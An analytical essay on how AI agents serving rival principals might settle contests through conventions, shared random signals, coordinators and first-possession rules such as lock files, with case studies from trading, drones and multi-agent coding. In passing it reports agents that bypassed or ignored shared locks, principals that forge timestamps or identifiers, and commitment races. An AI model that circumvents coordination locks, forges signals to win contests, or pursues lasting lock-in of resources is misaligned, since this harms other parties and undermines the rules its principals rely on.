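| Both choose S | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| They choose differently | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the symmetric version, every impartial standard of fairness recommends a fair coin that both can see. Each player then averages 2.5. In the asymmetric version, the standards disagree:

- Option B gives the highest total, 5 against 4.
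- Option S is best for whoever does worse, 2 against 1.
- A fair coin gives the highest product of the two payoffs, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is the standard John Nash proposed for bargaining.

If one principal's agent insists on B and the other's on S, both get nothing, although either would gain by giving in.

The same thing can happen with a shared random number. Suppose a prize is worth 8 to A and 4 to B, the two are evenly matched, and losing a fight lowers either one's payoff by 10. The total payoff is highest if A gets every prize, and the payoffs are equal if A gets one in three. The agents draw a number between 0 and 1 that both can see. B's agent uses the equal-payoff standard, so it lets A win only when the number is below 1/3. A's agent uses the highest-total standard, so it always claims the prize. They fight whenever the number is above 1/3, which is two-thirds of the time, and on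 average A gains 2 and B loses 2. Each would have done better under the other's standard, because both would have averaged 2.67 under B's and B would have broken even under A's.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating according to a chosen standard and punishing departures from it. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In asymmetric games, their scores fell slightly if they had the same standard and sharply if they had different ones. In a game of collecting coins, some agents punished moves that served their partner's standard because they treated those moves as cheating.

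A more flexible agent holds several standards and switches at random when its partner seems to follow a different one. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only if they had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts either of two standards ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. Principals therefore have some reason to make their agents insist on a single standard, and if they all do so, the clashes return.

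These were small simulations in which each agent knew the other's payoffs. Real principals would have reason to exaggerate how much they need the prize, so even agents that share a standard might not reach the same answer.

Clifton (2020) argues in the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that good reasoning about equilibria makes matters worse when players pick different ones. In his version of chicken, a player gains 1 by winning, loses 1 by yielding alone and loses 10 in a crash. Players who randomize separately crash in one meeting in a hundred. But if each plays its part in the peaceful equilibrium that favours it, neither yields and they always crash.

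### Learning the convention in force

Agents that did not train together can still learn how others behave. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents to drive around a grid, rewarding them for reaching a goal and penalizing them for collisions. Over 20 training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent moved from one kind of group to the other did badly.

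A newcomer then trained in simulation while also seeing 20 examples of how an existing group drove, two from each agent. It learned to drive on the group's side of the road, which it failed to do when it learned only by imitating the examples. Twenty examples were enough because its training method assumed that the group was following some equilibrium, so the examples only had to show which one.

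Lerer and Peysakhovich studied cases in which nobody gains by departing from the convention, and left cases of conflicting interests to future work. Their method should still work in a contest if the convention is firmly established. A newcomer that learns that owners always hold firm does best to yield to them, even if it would have preferred another rule. The method doesn't help two newcomers that have no established convention to observe.

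In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied how a population can start a convention when its members have different preferences. They put 24 agents in a simulated field with berries of five colours. Each agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of them were the same colour, and agents could replant unripe berries in any colour, so everyone gained if one colour took over.

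In one run, 11 agents preferred red and the rest belonged to three groups of 4 or 5 with other favourites. Each group first planted its own colour, but later the blue group and then the yellow group learned to plant red. Four groups of equal size struggled to start a convention, and their members spent more time temporarily knocking one another out of the game. When the field began entirely yellow, the agents left it that way, even in a test where all of them preferred red.

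The outcome usually favoured the largest group, although a group of 8 with a strong enough preference could shift it away from the favourite of the other 16. Among commercial agents, the most widely used one might therefore set the rule. However, Köster and colleagues' agents learned together over many episodes, and those that gave in still earned half of what they would have earned from their favourite. Commercial agents may meet a rival only once, and the loser of a contest may get nothing.

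Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that the usual training prepares AI for this. They argue that it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, while a deployed system changes how others act and so makes its own training outdated. The agents in the berry field, by contrast, adapted to one another throughout. A booking agent trained only against earlier versions of its rivals might not notice that they had switched to a different rule.

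### Signals that someone can forge or choose

Airline crews don't mind losing a tie-break by transponder number, but rival agents would, so their principals would try to influence the result. If the lower identification number wins, a principal that can choose its agent's number will choose the lowest. If a registry assigns numbers at random, the principal can register repeatedly and keep the lowest number it gets. A principal that draws n numbers has an n/(n + 1) chance of beating a rival that draws one, so nine registrations win 90% of such contests.

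Timestamps have a similar weakness, because an agent can falsely report an earlier time unless a clock that neither side controls records it. A principal can also edit a version number. Accurate version numbers would cause a different problem, because an agent that could never update would lose every time and have no reason to respect the rule. Grafen made this argument about animals on the losing side of a divisive asymmetry.

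Digital signatures let an agent prove that it holds a particular secret key, which stops others from copying its identity, but they don't stop one operator from holding a thousand keys. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate AI systems and spread the cost of training over millions of instances. In a lottery with one ticket per agent, an operator with nine agents beats a rival with one in 90% of draws, the same advantage a single agent would get by registering nine times.

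The rival can respond by running more agents too. Suppose that a prize is worth V to each of two operators and that running an agent costs s. An operator with n agents against m expects

V × n/(n + m) − s × n.

If the prize is worth V and each agent costs s to run, neither operator can gain by changing its number of agents when both run V/(4s). Each wins half the time but spends a quarter of the prize's value. If V is 4, each nets 1 on average, instead of the 2 that a fair coin would give. The lottery prevents fights, but the operators together waste half the prize's value on agents that only hold tickets.

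Giving each principal one ticket removes this incentive, but someone then has to know who is behind each agent. That is feasible on a platform that already checks its customers' identities, and harder on the open internet, where a company could enter through several subsidiaries.

Two agents that distrust each other can create a signal that neither chooses. The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in the early 1980s how to toss a coin fairly by telephone. A modern version works like this:

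1. Each agent picks a secret random number and sends the other a scrambled form of it. The scrambled form doesn't reveal the number, but it would expose any later change.
2. Both agents then reveal their numbers.
3. If the sum is even, A holds firm. If it is odd, B does.

Whoever reveals second learns the result first and could pretend to lose the connection. The rule therefore has to count silence as a loss, which sometimes punishes an honest agent with a bad connection. It also has to allow only one toss per prize. Given three tosses, an agent that could challenge again after each loss would have an 87.5% chance of winning at least once.

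### A coordinator for self-interested agents

A trusted third party could run the draw instead, as the referee does in Aumann's theory. In *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026) designed such a coordinator for airlines with aircraft waiting to leave their gates. It recommends which aircraft each airline should release, but the airline decides. It looks for the correlated equilibrium with the least total delay.

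The coordinator doesn't know exactly what delays cost each airline, so an airline might gain by disobeying a recommendation that seemed to suit it. Im and colleagues therefore require obeying to be the better choice with a set probability, such as 90%, which means the estimated gain from obeying must exceed zero by a safety margin. In the hawk-dove example with V = 4 and C = 6, the loser of a coin toss does better by 1 if it yields than if it fights. If the coordinator's estimate of that gain has a normally distributed error, a margin of 1 gives 90% confidence only when the error's standard deviation is below about 0.78.

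Im and colleagues simulated an airport with two runways. Once nine aircraft were waiting, finding the best equilibrium took longer than the four minutes available, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. A shortcut that mixes only outcomes that would be stable without any signal stayed within the limit with 14 aircraft. It produced somewhat more delay than the full search, but in heavy traffic both did better than first come, first served.

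The shortcut can yield less than private signals. In Aumann's version of chicken, it could give each player only 4.5 on average, the same as a public coin, while the best private signals give 5.25.

At least one airline disobeyed in 10 to 20% of trials when the shortcut ignored uncertainty about costs, and less often when it accounted for that uncertainty. But the disobedience came from random errors added to the airlines' costs. No simulated airline lied about its costs, doubted the coordinator or planned ahead, and the researchers didn't test the method with AI agents.

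A coordinator also decides whom the convention favours. One that minimized total delay could make the same airline wait every time if holding back its aircraft always added the least delay. A coordinator owned by one of the rivals could deliberately favour its owner, since agents may follow even a biased draw. Agents would need a way to check the draws, and their principals would need some say over the odds before agreeing to use them.

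### Agreements after the draw and commitments before it

Rivals of unequal strength may want unequal odds. Clifton describes a solution from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries that agree on their chances in a war could have a trusted simulator draw a winner at those odds instead of fighting. Suppose the territory is worth 10, A would win 70% of wars, and each side loses 2 by fighting. War gives A an average of 5 and B an average of 1, while the simulated war gives them averages of 7 and 3.

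But if A loses the draw, conceding gives it nothing, while a real war still gives it 5 on average. Before the draw, both sides prefer the simulator's odds to war, but the simulator doesn't make the loser yield. Clifton names this difficulty of making credible commitments as one of the two most plausible reasons for rational parties to go to war, along with private information that each side has reason to misrepresent.

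The ability to commit can also destroy a working convention. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Clifton warns that AI agents, or the people overseeing them, might rush to commit to a threat before their rivals do, a danger known as a commitment race.

Suppose two principals can use a fair coin to settle a hawk-dove contest with V = 4 and C = 6. Before the toss, each can irrevocably set its agent to hold firm, and the other agent will see this. If neither does, the coin gives each principal the same average payoff as if both had yielded. If only one does, its agent wins unopposed, and if both do, the agents fight. These are the payoffs of the original contest, so the coin leaves the principals no better off.

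Committing is worthwhile only if the rival can see the commitment. Otherwise the rival follows the coin, and the committed agent gets 4 when the coin favours it and −1 when it doesn't. That averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by following the coin too. Clifton makes the same point about the steering wheel, but adds that transparency can also help a country avoid making a dangerous commitment at the same time as its rival, because close monitoring may detect the rival's attempt to build a doomsday device.

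A principal can protect itself by committing its agent to follow the coin whatever the rival has announced. The rival then gets only 1.5 from committing early, so it has no reason to do so. This works only if the rival believes that the agent will fight for an average of −1 when it could yield for 0. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can be used both to threaten and to defend against threats, but they also list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks. In the example of the prize worth 8 to one agent and 4 to the other, two agents irrevocably committed to different readings of the same random number would keep fighting in two-thirds of their meetings, even after both had recognized the mistake.

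## First possession among automated agents and the advantage of arriving early

First possession is the rule that whoever takes an unowned thing first keeps it. Agents that follow it don't have to negotiate odds or estimate how much each side wants the thing, and two agents that would argue over how to read a random number can often agree on which of them got there first. People have long settled claims to land, game and minerals this way, and engineers have built the same rule into software that AI agents now use. The rule favors whoever has the fastest machine or happened to start early.

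### Why the rule suits machines

If two programs ask an operating system to create a folder with the same name, one succeeds and the other gets an error message. Programmers call such an operation atomic because nothing can happen halfway through it. According to lecture slides from UT Austin on running several coding agents at once, any atomic claim is enough to divide tasks among them, as long as each agent also works on its own copy of the files.

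Both agents see the same record, which identifies one winner, so nobody has to judge who deserves the prize. But somebody has to keep the record, and rivals would have to trust whoever does.

Lawyers and economists have argued over whether simplicity is enough to justify the first-possession rule. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defends the rule as simpler and more reliable than its rivals, and so resistant to error. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, replies that any rule that ranks claimants on a single scale will also produce a single owner. A rule that the longer thumb wins would do so. Nobody can grow a longer thumb to win a contest, but an agent's principal can pay for a faster connection, and once claimants start paying to arrive first, arrival is no longer an arbitrary cue.

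### What a race costs

Suppose that two agents race for a prize worth 100. Each spends money on speed, the faster one wins, and neither gets its money back. Spending a predictable amount is a bad plan, because a rival that expected 30 would spend 31. If the two are equally matched, in equilibrium each spends a random amount, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. An agent that spends 40 wins 40% of the time and so breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount in that range. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend the whole value of the prize, whereas a fair coin flip would give each an average of 50 with no spending.

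If A can buy speed at half B's price, A can always secure a gain of 50, because B will never spend more than 100 and A can match B's top speed for 50. In equilibrium, A averages exactly that gain. B stays out of half the races, wins a quarter of all races and breaks even on average. Together they spend an average of 50, compared with 100 when both pay the same price. Unequal racers therefore waste less, but the better-equipped one gets the entire net gain.

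Racing can also make people claim things too soon. Lueck (1995) modeled this problem in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, and Lueck and Miceli (2004) set out the models in full in *Property Law*. Suppose that staking a claim to an asset costs 100, the interest rate is 5% a year, and the asset's income grows by 3% a year. Someone with no rivals would wait until the asset yielded 5 a year, because until then the interest on 100 exceeds the income. With rivals, someone will stake the claim as soon as income reaches 2 a year, about 30 years too early, because the asset is then worth 2/(0.05 − 0.03) = 100, which is the cost of claiming it. The winner gains nothing, though the right to wait without rivals would have been worth about 33 at that moment.

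If one claimant could stake the claim for 80 while its rivals had to pay 100, it would claim just before they did and keep 20. That gain is only its cost advantage over the next-best rival, and it can disappear if rivals can buy the same technology. But Lueck and Miceli cite models in which a claimant that knows its rival is better equipped never enters, so nothing is wasted on racing. Agents that could verify one another's speed might therefore race less than agents that have to guess.

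Racing to be first causes a different kind of waste when people can own only what they take from a stock, not the stock itself. Hunters could own a dead bison but not a living herd, so each had reason to kill animals before others did. This kind of race damages the resource instead of using up money beforehand. Agents that share a free service with limited capacity are in the same position, since any request an agent holds back leaves room for a rival's.

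Researchers disagree about how much real races waste. Allen (2020) writes that every allocation based on first possession leads to full dissipation "at the margin", which still allows claimants with lower costs to keep some of the value. Lueck and Miceli list studies of homesteading and water rights that attribute wasteful races to the rule, and studies of homesteading, mining, patents and the radio spectrum that found little waste.

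### Coding agents and lock files

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 divided up the work of writing a 100,000-line program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file, called a lock, to a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, git, the software that synchronized their work, made the second choose another. A copy removed its lock after finishing the task and sharing the result.

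Carlini reports that the copies usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. Copies of a model would be expected to collide when they choose this way, as they did in the experiments where no label told them apart. The lock resolved these collisions by making the loser's next step different from the winner's.

But locks can divide work only if there are several tasks to claim. When the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug, each fixed it, and they overwrote one another's changes. First possession couldn't divide a single task, so Carlini used random assignment to create separate ones. He compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with an established compiler and the rest with Claude's compiler, so that different copies hit different bugs.

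Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, had less success with locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published by the company in January 2026, describes agents that checked a shared file, claimed a task and updated their status. Some held locks too long or forgot to release them, some failed while holding one, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Part of the problem was probably that the lock protected the shared list, which every agent needed, whereas each of Carlini's locks covered a single task.

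Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Lin says this was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. The company got better results by having some agents create tasks and others do them.

A first-possession rule has to define what counts as being first. The question arose in a legal dispute over a fox that one hunter was chasing and another killed. *Right on Time* (Oliar and Stern, 2019) describes a trade-off in which awarding ownership early risks giving it to someone who can't make good use of it, while awarding it late prolongs the contest and the waste. A lock awards a task before the work is done, so an agent that stalls can block the task indefinitely. If agents instead race to submit finished work, a stalled agent can't block the others, but several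 may do the same job, and all but one will have wasted their effort.

The agents in these projects shared a goal, so an agent lost nothing when another claimed a task first. The projects show that first possession is easy to program and that some agents handle it badly, but not whether an agent working for a rival would respect a lock file that it could delete.

### Trading algorithms

Stock exchanges have long applied a first-possession rule to competing trading programs. An exchange generally processes orders one at a time, and the earliest order at a given price goes first. Suppose a firm is offering a share at £10.00 in London when news elsewhere raises the share's value to £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while other firms' programs try to buy at the old price. The first message the exchange processes determines whether the firm withdraws its offer or a rival buys the share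 at £10.00.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races with data that earlier researchers lacked. Ordinary market records show completed trades and cancellations, but not the failed attempts by traders who arrived too late. They obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. According to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data contained 2.2 billion messages.

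Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money a second later. But because races were so frequent, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

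Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the outdated offers but had posted only 42% of them, so much of the money came from firms outside the six. Traders who post offers have to charge more to cover these losses. The researchers estimate that ending the races would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%.

Firms have paid for microwave links between markets and for space beside the exchanges' computers. The theory predicts that equal firms would spend about as much on speed as the races are worth. The dominance of six firms suggests that the leaders keep some of that value, as the racer with lower costs does in the example with a prize of 100. The study measured the prizes but not what firms spent to win them.

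In about 4% of races on exchanges, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Neither side can control these delays, so chance effectively decides those races.

### Reserving the sky for drones

Drone operators in parts of Europe have to reserve their routes before flying. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) covers airspace that a country has set aside for drones supported by digital traffic services. A service provider approves a flight if its path doesn't cross one that another operator has already reserved for the same time. Special operations, such as police and rescue flights, get priority. When conflicting requests have equal priority, the one that arrived first is approved.

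Ordinary aviation also serves aircraft in order of arrival, but an aircraft usually has to reach a runway or a stretch of sky to be first, while a drone operator can be first by sending a message. In *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, Evans, Egorov and Munn simulated two companies delivering packages from warehouses 12 kilometres apart. Whichever company filed a flight plan first kept it, and the other had to delay its take-off until the way was clear. One company filed when it wanted to leave, and the other filed up to 30 minutes ahead.

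In a simulation of two drone companies with 25 flights an hour each, filing early made almost no difference, because average delays never exceeded nine seconds. With 250 flights an hour each, the company that filed 30 minutes ahead waited just over half an hour on average, while its rival waited more than an hour and three-quarters. In a similar simulation of air taxis, the early filer waited about one minute and its rival more than 20. The drones could avoid one another only by waiting on the ground, so real operators that could also change route would probably have shorter delays. The rule gave a large advantage only when the sky was crowded, so a trial with a few drones would make it look fair.

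Some operators can't file early. *A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management* (2025) contrasts a farm inspection, which a company can plan days ahead, with an urban delivery, which begins when a customer places an order. Under the European rule, operators that plan ahead could monopolize the airspace. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that some people call the rule fair because everyone has the same chance to be first, while others call it unfair because it favours operators that can plan ahead.

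Operators might also reserve more than they need. Aviation Today (2023) quotes a specialist who worries that companies could fill an area with flight plans and keep others out, with no guarantee that they would ever fly. Because a reservation costs little, a company unsure of its schedule has reason to make several.

Speed starts to matter when many requests arrive together. Jessen's *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) simulates a city where a sudden airspace restriction forces 40 planned flights to find new slots at once. Two service providers check the new plans and record them in a shared database. At first, one provider's flight failed to get a slot every time, but its chances improved as Jessen slowed the other provider's connection. An operator could submit its plan first and still lose, because the outcome depends on when its provider finishes checking the plan and records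 it.

Each time a provider recorded a plan, the other might have to restart its own check. With 40 requests in 30 seconds, some checks took nearly 30 seconds. A drone that strays from its plan in flight has 60 seconds to get a new one before it must declare a problem, and a race among routine flights could use up half of that time. Jessen concludes that a system like this needs a way to queue or prioritize requests.

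### Would early claims last?

The larger fear is lock-in, meaning that whoever claims things first stays ahead for good. If AI agents settle most contests by first possession, the companies that deploy agents early could own whatever matters. That would require four conditions at once: claims last, few unclaimed things remain, early claims help to win later ones, and latecomers can't force a change.

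How long a claim lasts varies greatly. A trading win lasts an instant, a drone reservation covers one flight, and a coding agent gives up its lock when the task is done. Claims to airport landing slots last much longer because, as Evans and colleagues note, the busiest airports give preference to airlines that have held slots in the past. Governments can also turn short-lived claims into lasting ones. Lueck and Miceli point out that regulators often allocate fishing quotas according to past catches and pollution permits according to past emissions. If a computing platform gave agents permanent quotas in proportion to their past use, agents that expected this would use as much as possible beforehand to get larger quotas.

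Scarcity also affects the advantage of arriving early. New programming tasks keep appearing, and a delivery company that misses one slot can usually find another unless the sky is full, but some resources don't renew themselves. Martin Elvis, Alanna Krolikowski and Tony Milligan argued in 2021 that the most useful places on the Moon are a handful of small sites, so a few early missions could crowd out later ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory there, but a US law of 2015 lets American companies own the resources they extract. As under the bison rule, a company could own the ice it dug out of a crater but not the crater, so it would have reason to dig quickly.

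An early claim can help an agent win later ones if it lowers the agent's costs. Suppose that the two equal agents race for a prize of 100, and the winner then has half its rival's costs in a second race for another 100. As before, that advantage is worth 50, so the first race is really for 150. If both agents foresee this, they will spend 150 between them in the first race, and neither gains on average over the two races. An agent that gets the first claim by accident, before anyone thinks it worth racing for, keeps the whole advantage, so lock-in is most profitable to those who arrive before others notice the prize. Lueck and Miceli expect cost advantages to shrink as rivals learn to copy the leader. The nine weeks of data on the six dominant trading firms can't test this, because they don't show whether the same firms were winning years later.

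The weakest premise is probably that latecomers can't force a change. Lueck and Miceli note that countries claimed orbital positions for satellites on a first-come basis, and that the Law of the Sea conference rejected that rule for minerals on the deep seabed. Developing countries had much influence in both cases. They feared that the best orbital positions would be gone by the time they could launch satellites. In the 1980s they persuaded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates satellites' orbits and frequencies, to reserve positions for every member country in some frequency bands. These latecomers had votes, and the rich countries wanted their cooperation on other matters. Latecomers with neither votes nor anything to lose may fight instead, as Grafen's desperados do.

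AI could remove some of these routes. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve an institution's goals exactly and enforce them for millions of years. Human institutions change because their founders die, their successors want different things, and outsiders overthrow them. AI systems could copy their goals without error, and a sufficiently powerful institution could defeat any outsider. The argument covers what would be feasible for an institution that already had overwhelming power, and it doesn't show that first possession would lead to one. But if early claimants did gain that power, neither votes nor desperation would help latecomers.

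Some latecomers can buy a slot instead of fighting for it. Suppose that A holds a slot worth 4 to it and 10 to B, and B buys it for 7. The slot then goes to the party that can make better use of it, as the Coase theorem predicts. The theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing and ownership is clear, resources end up allocated efficiently no matter who owned them first. But B still has to pay A 7 because A arrived first. Trade therefore corrects inefficient use without removing the inequality, and a latecomer with no money can't take part.

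Newcomers can also avoid a claimed resource by using a substitute, such as a new airport near a full one. This works better for computing capacity, which companies can build, than for orbits or lunar ice.

### Ways to limit the advantage

| Remedy | Effect on the race to be first | Effect on a lasting advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that expire | Repeats it at each expiry | Limits it to the term | A holder can lose something it is still using |
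| Use it or lose it | Little | Ends only idle claims | Holders use things wastefully to keep them |
| Batch auctions | Almost removes the value of a tiny head start | None if the same bidders keep winning | Somebody has to run and police the sale |
| Redrawn lotteries | Removes it if each claimant gets one ticket | Removes it | The winner may have little use for the prize, or little reason to improve it |

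Expiring locks would have solved some of Cursor's problems. If a lock expired after an hour, an agent that failed in the first minute would block the task for 59 more minutes instead of forever. But an agent that needed 61 minutes would lose its claim, and another would start the same work. A common solution in computing is a short lock that the holder renews while it is running. The program that controls the agent can do this, so the lock expires soon after the agent fails, though not if the agent is only stuck.

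Renewal is a use-it-or-lose-it rule, like those courts apply to some rights in minerals, water and trademarks. Airports often take back a slot that an airline uses less than 80% of the time, and airlines have sometimes flown nearly empty planes to keep theirs. The ITU cancels a satellite reservation if the operator doesn't bring it into use within seven years. Tonga filed for 16 orbital positions in the late 1980s, far more than a country of about 100,000 people could use, then gave up most of them after objections and leased out others. Under these rules a claimant must use what it claimed or find somebody who will, but it can still profit from claiming it first.

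Aquilina and colleagues discuss batch auctions as the remedy for the speed race in trading. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and process them together, so that firms would compete on price. If the interval were a tenth of a second, a firm that was 5 millionths of a second faster would benefit only when news arrived in the last 5 millionths, which is one time in 20,000. Faster equipment would no longer be worth the expense.

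Auctions also change where the money goes. Two equal agents racing for a prize of 100 spend 100 on speed that nobody else can use. In an auction, one would pay about 100 to the seller, and if the two shared the proceeds, each would end up 50 better off. Sharing also compensates the loser for yielding. But Lueck and Miceli warn that auctions have costs that first possession avoids. Somebody has to define the thing, design the sale and protect the winner's rights, and interested parties will lobby to bend the rules. Auctions also can't allocate things that haven't been discovered yet.

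For drones, Evans and colleagues suggest limiting how early a request can gain priority. If the limit were five minutes before departure, a company that filed 30 minutes ahead would have no advantage over one that filed five minutes ahead, though both would still beat a company that filed at take-off. Tied requests would need another tie-breaker. Under the 2025 proposal from Madrid, decisions would be delayed and each operator would get a limited number of tokens to spend on its most important flights. The authorities would choose how to distribute the tokens, so they could favour operators that had lost out before. A lottery would be simpler and would not require judging who had lost out.

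Redrawing a lottery too often discourages holders from investing in their slots, a problem that doesn't arise with the other remedies. Suppose the holder of a slot can spend 40 on an improvement that brings in 70 in the next period, and a payoff one period away is worth 90% as much as one today. A holder that is sure to keep the slot expects a return worth 63 today, so it makes the improvement. If a fair coin reassigns the slot every period, the expected return is worth only 31.5, so the holder doesn't. Longer terms reduce this problem but give the loser more reason to fight. In the earlier coin example, with the same discount, the limit on a term was three periods if winning a fight also won the slot until the next toss. With a three-period term, the holder would still find the improvement worthwhile in the first two periods.
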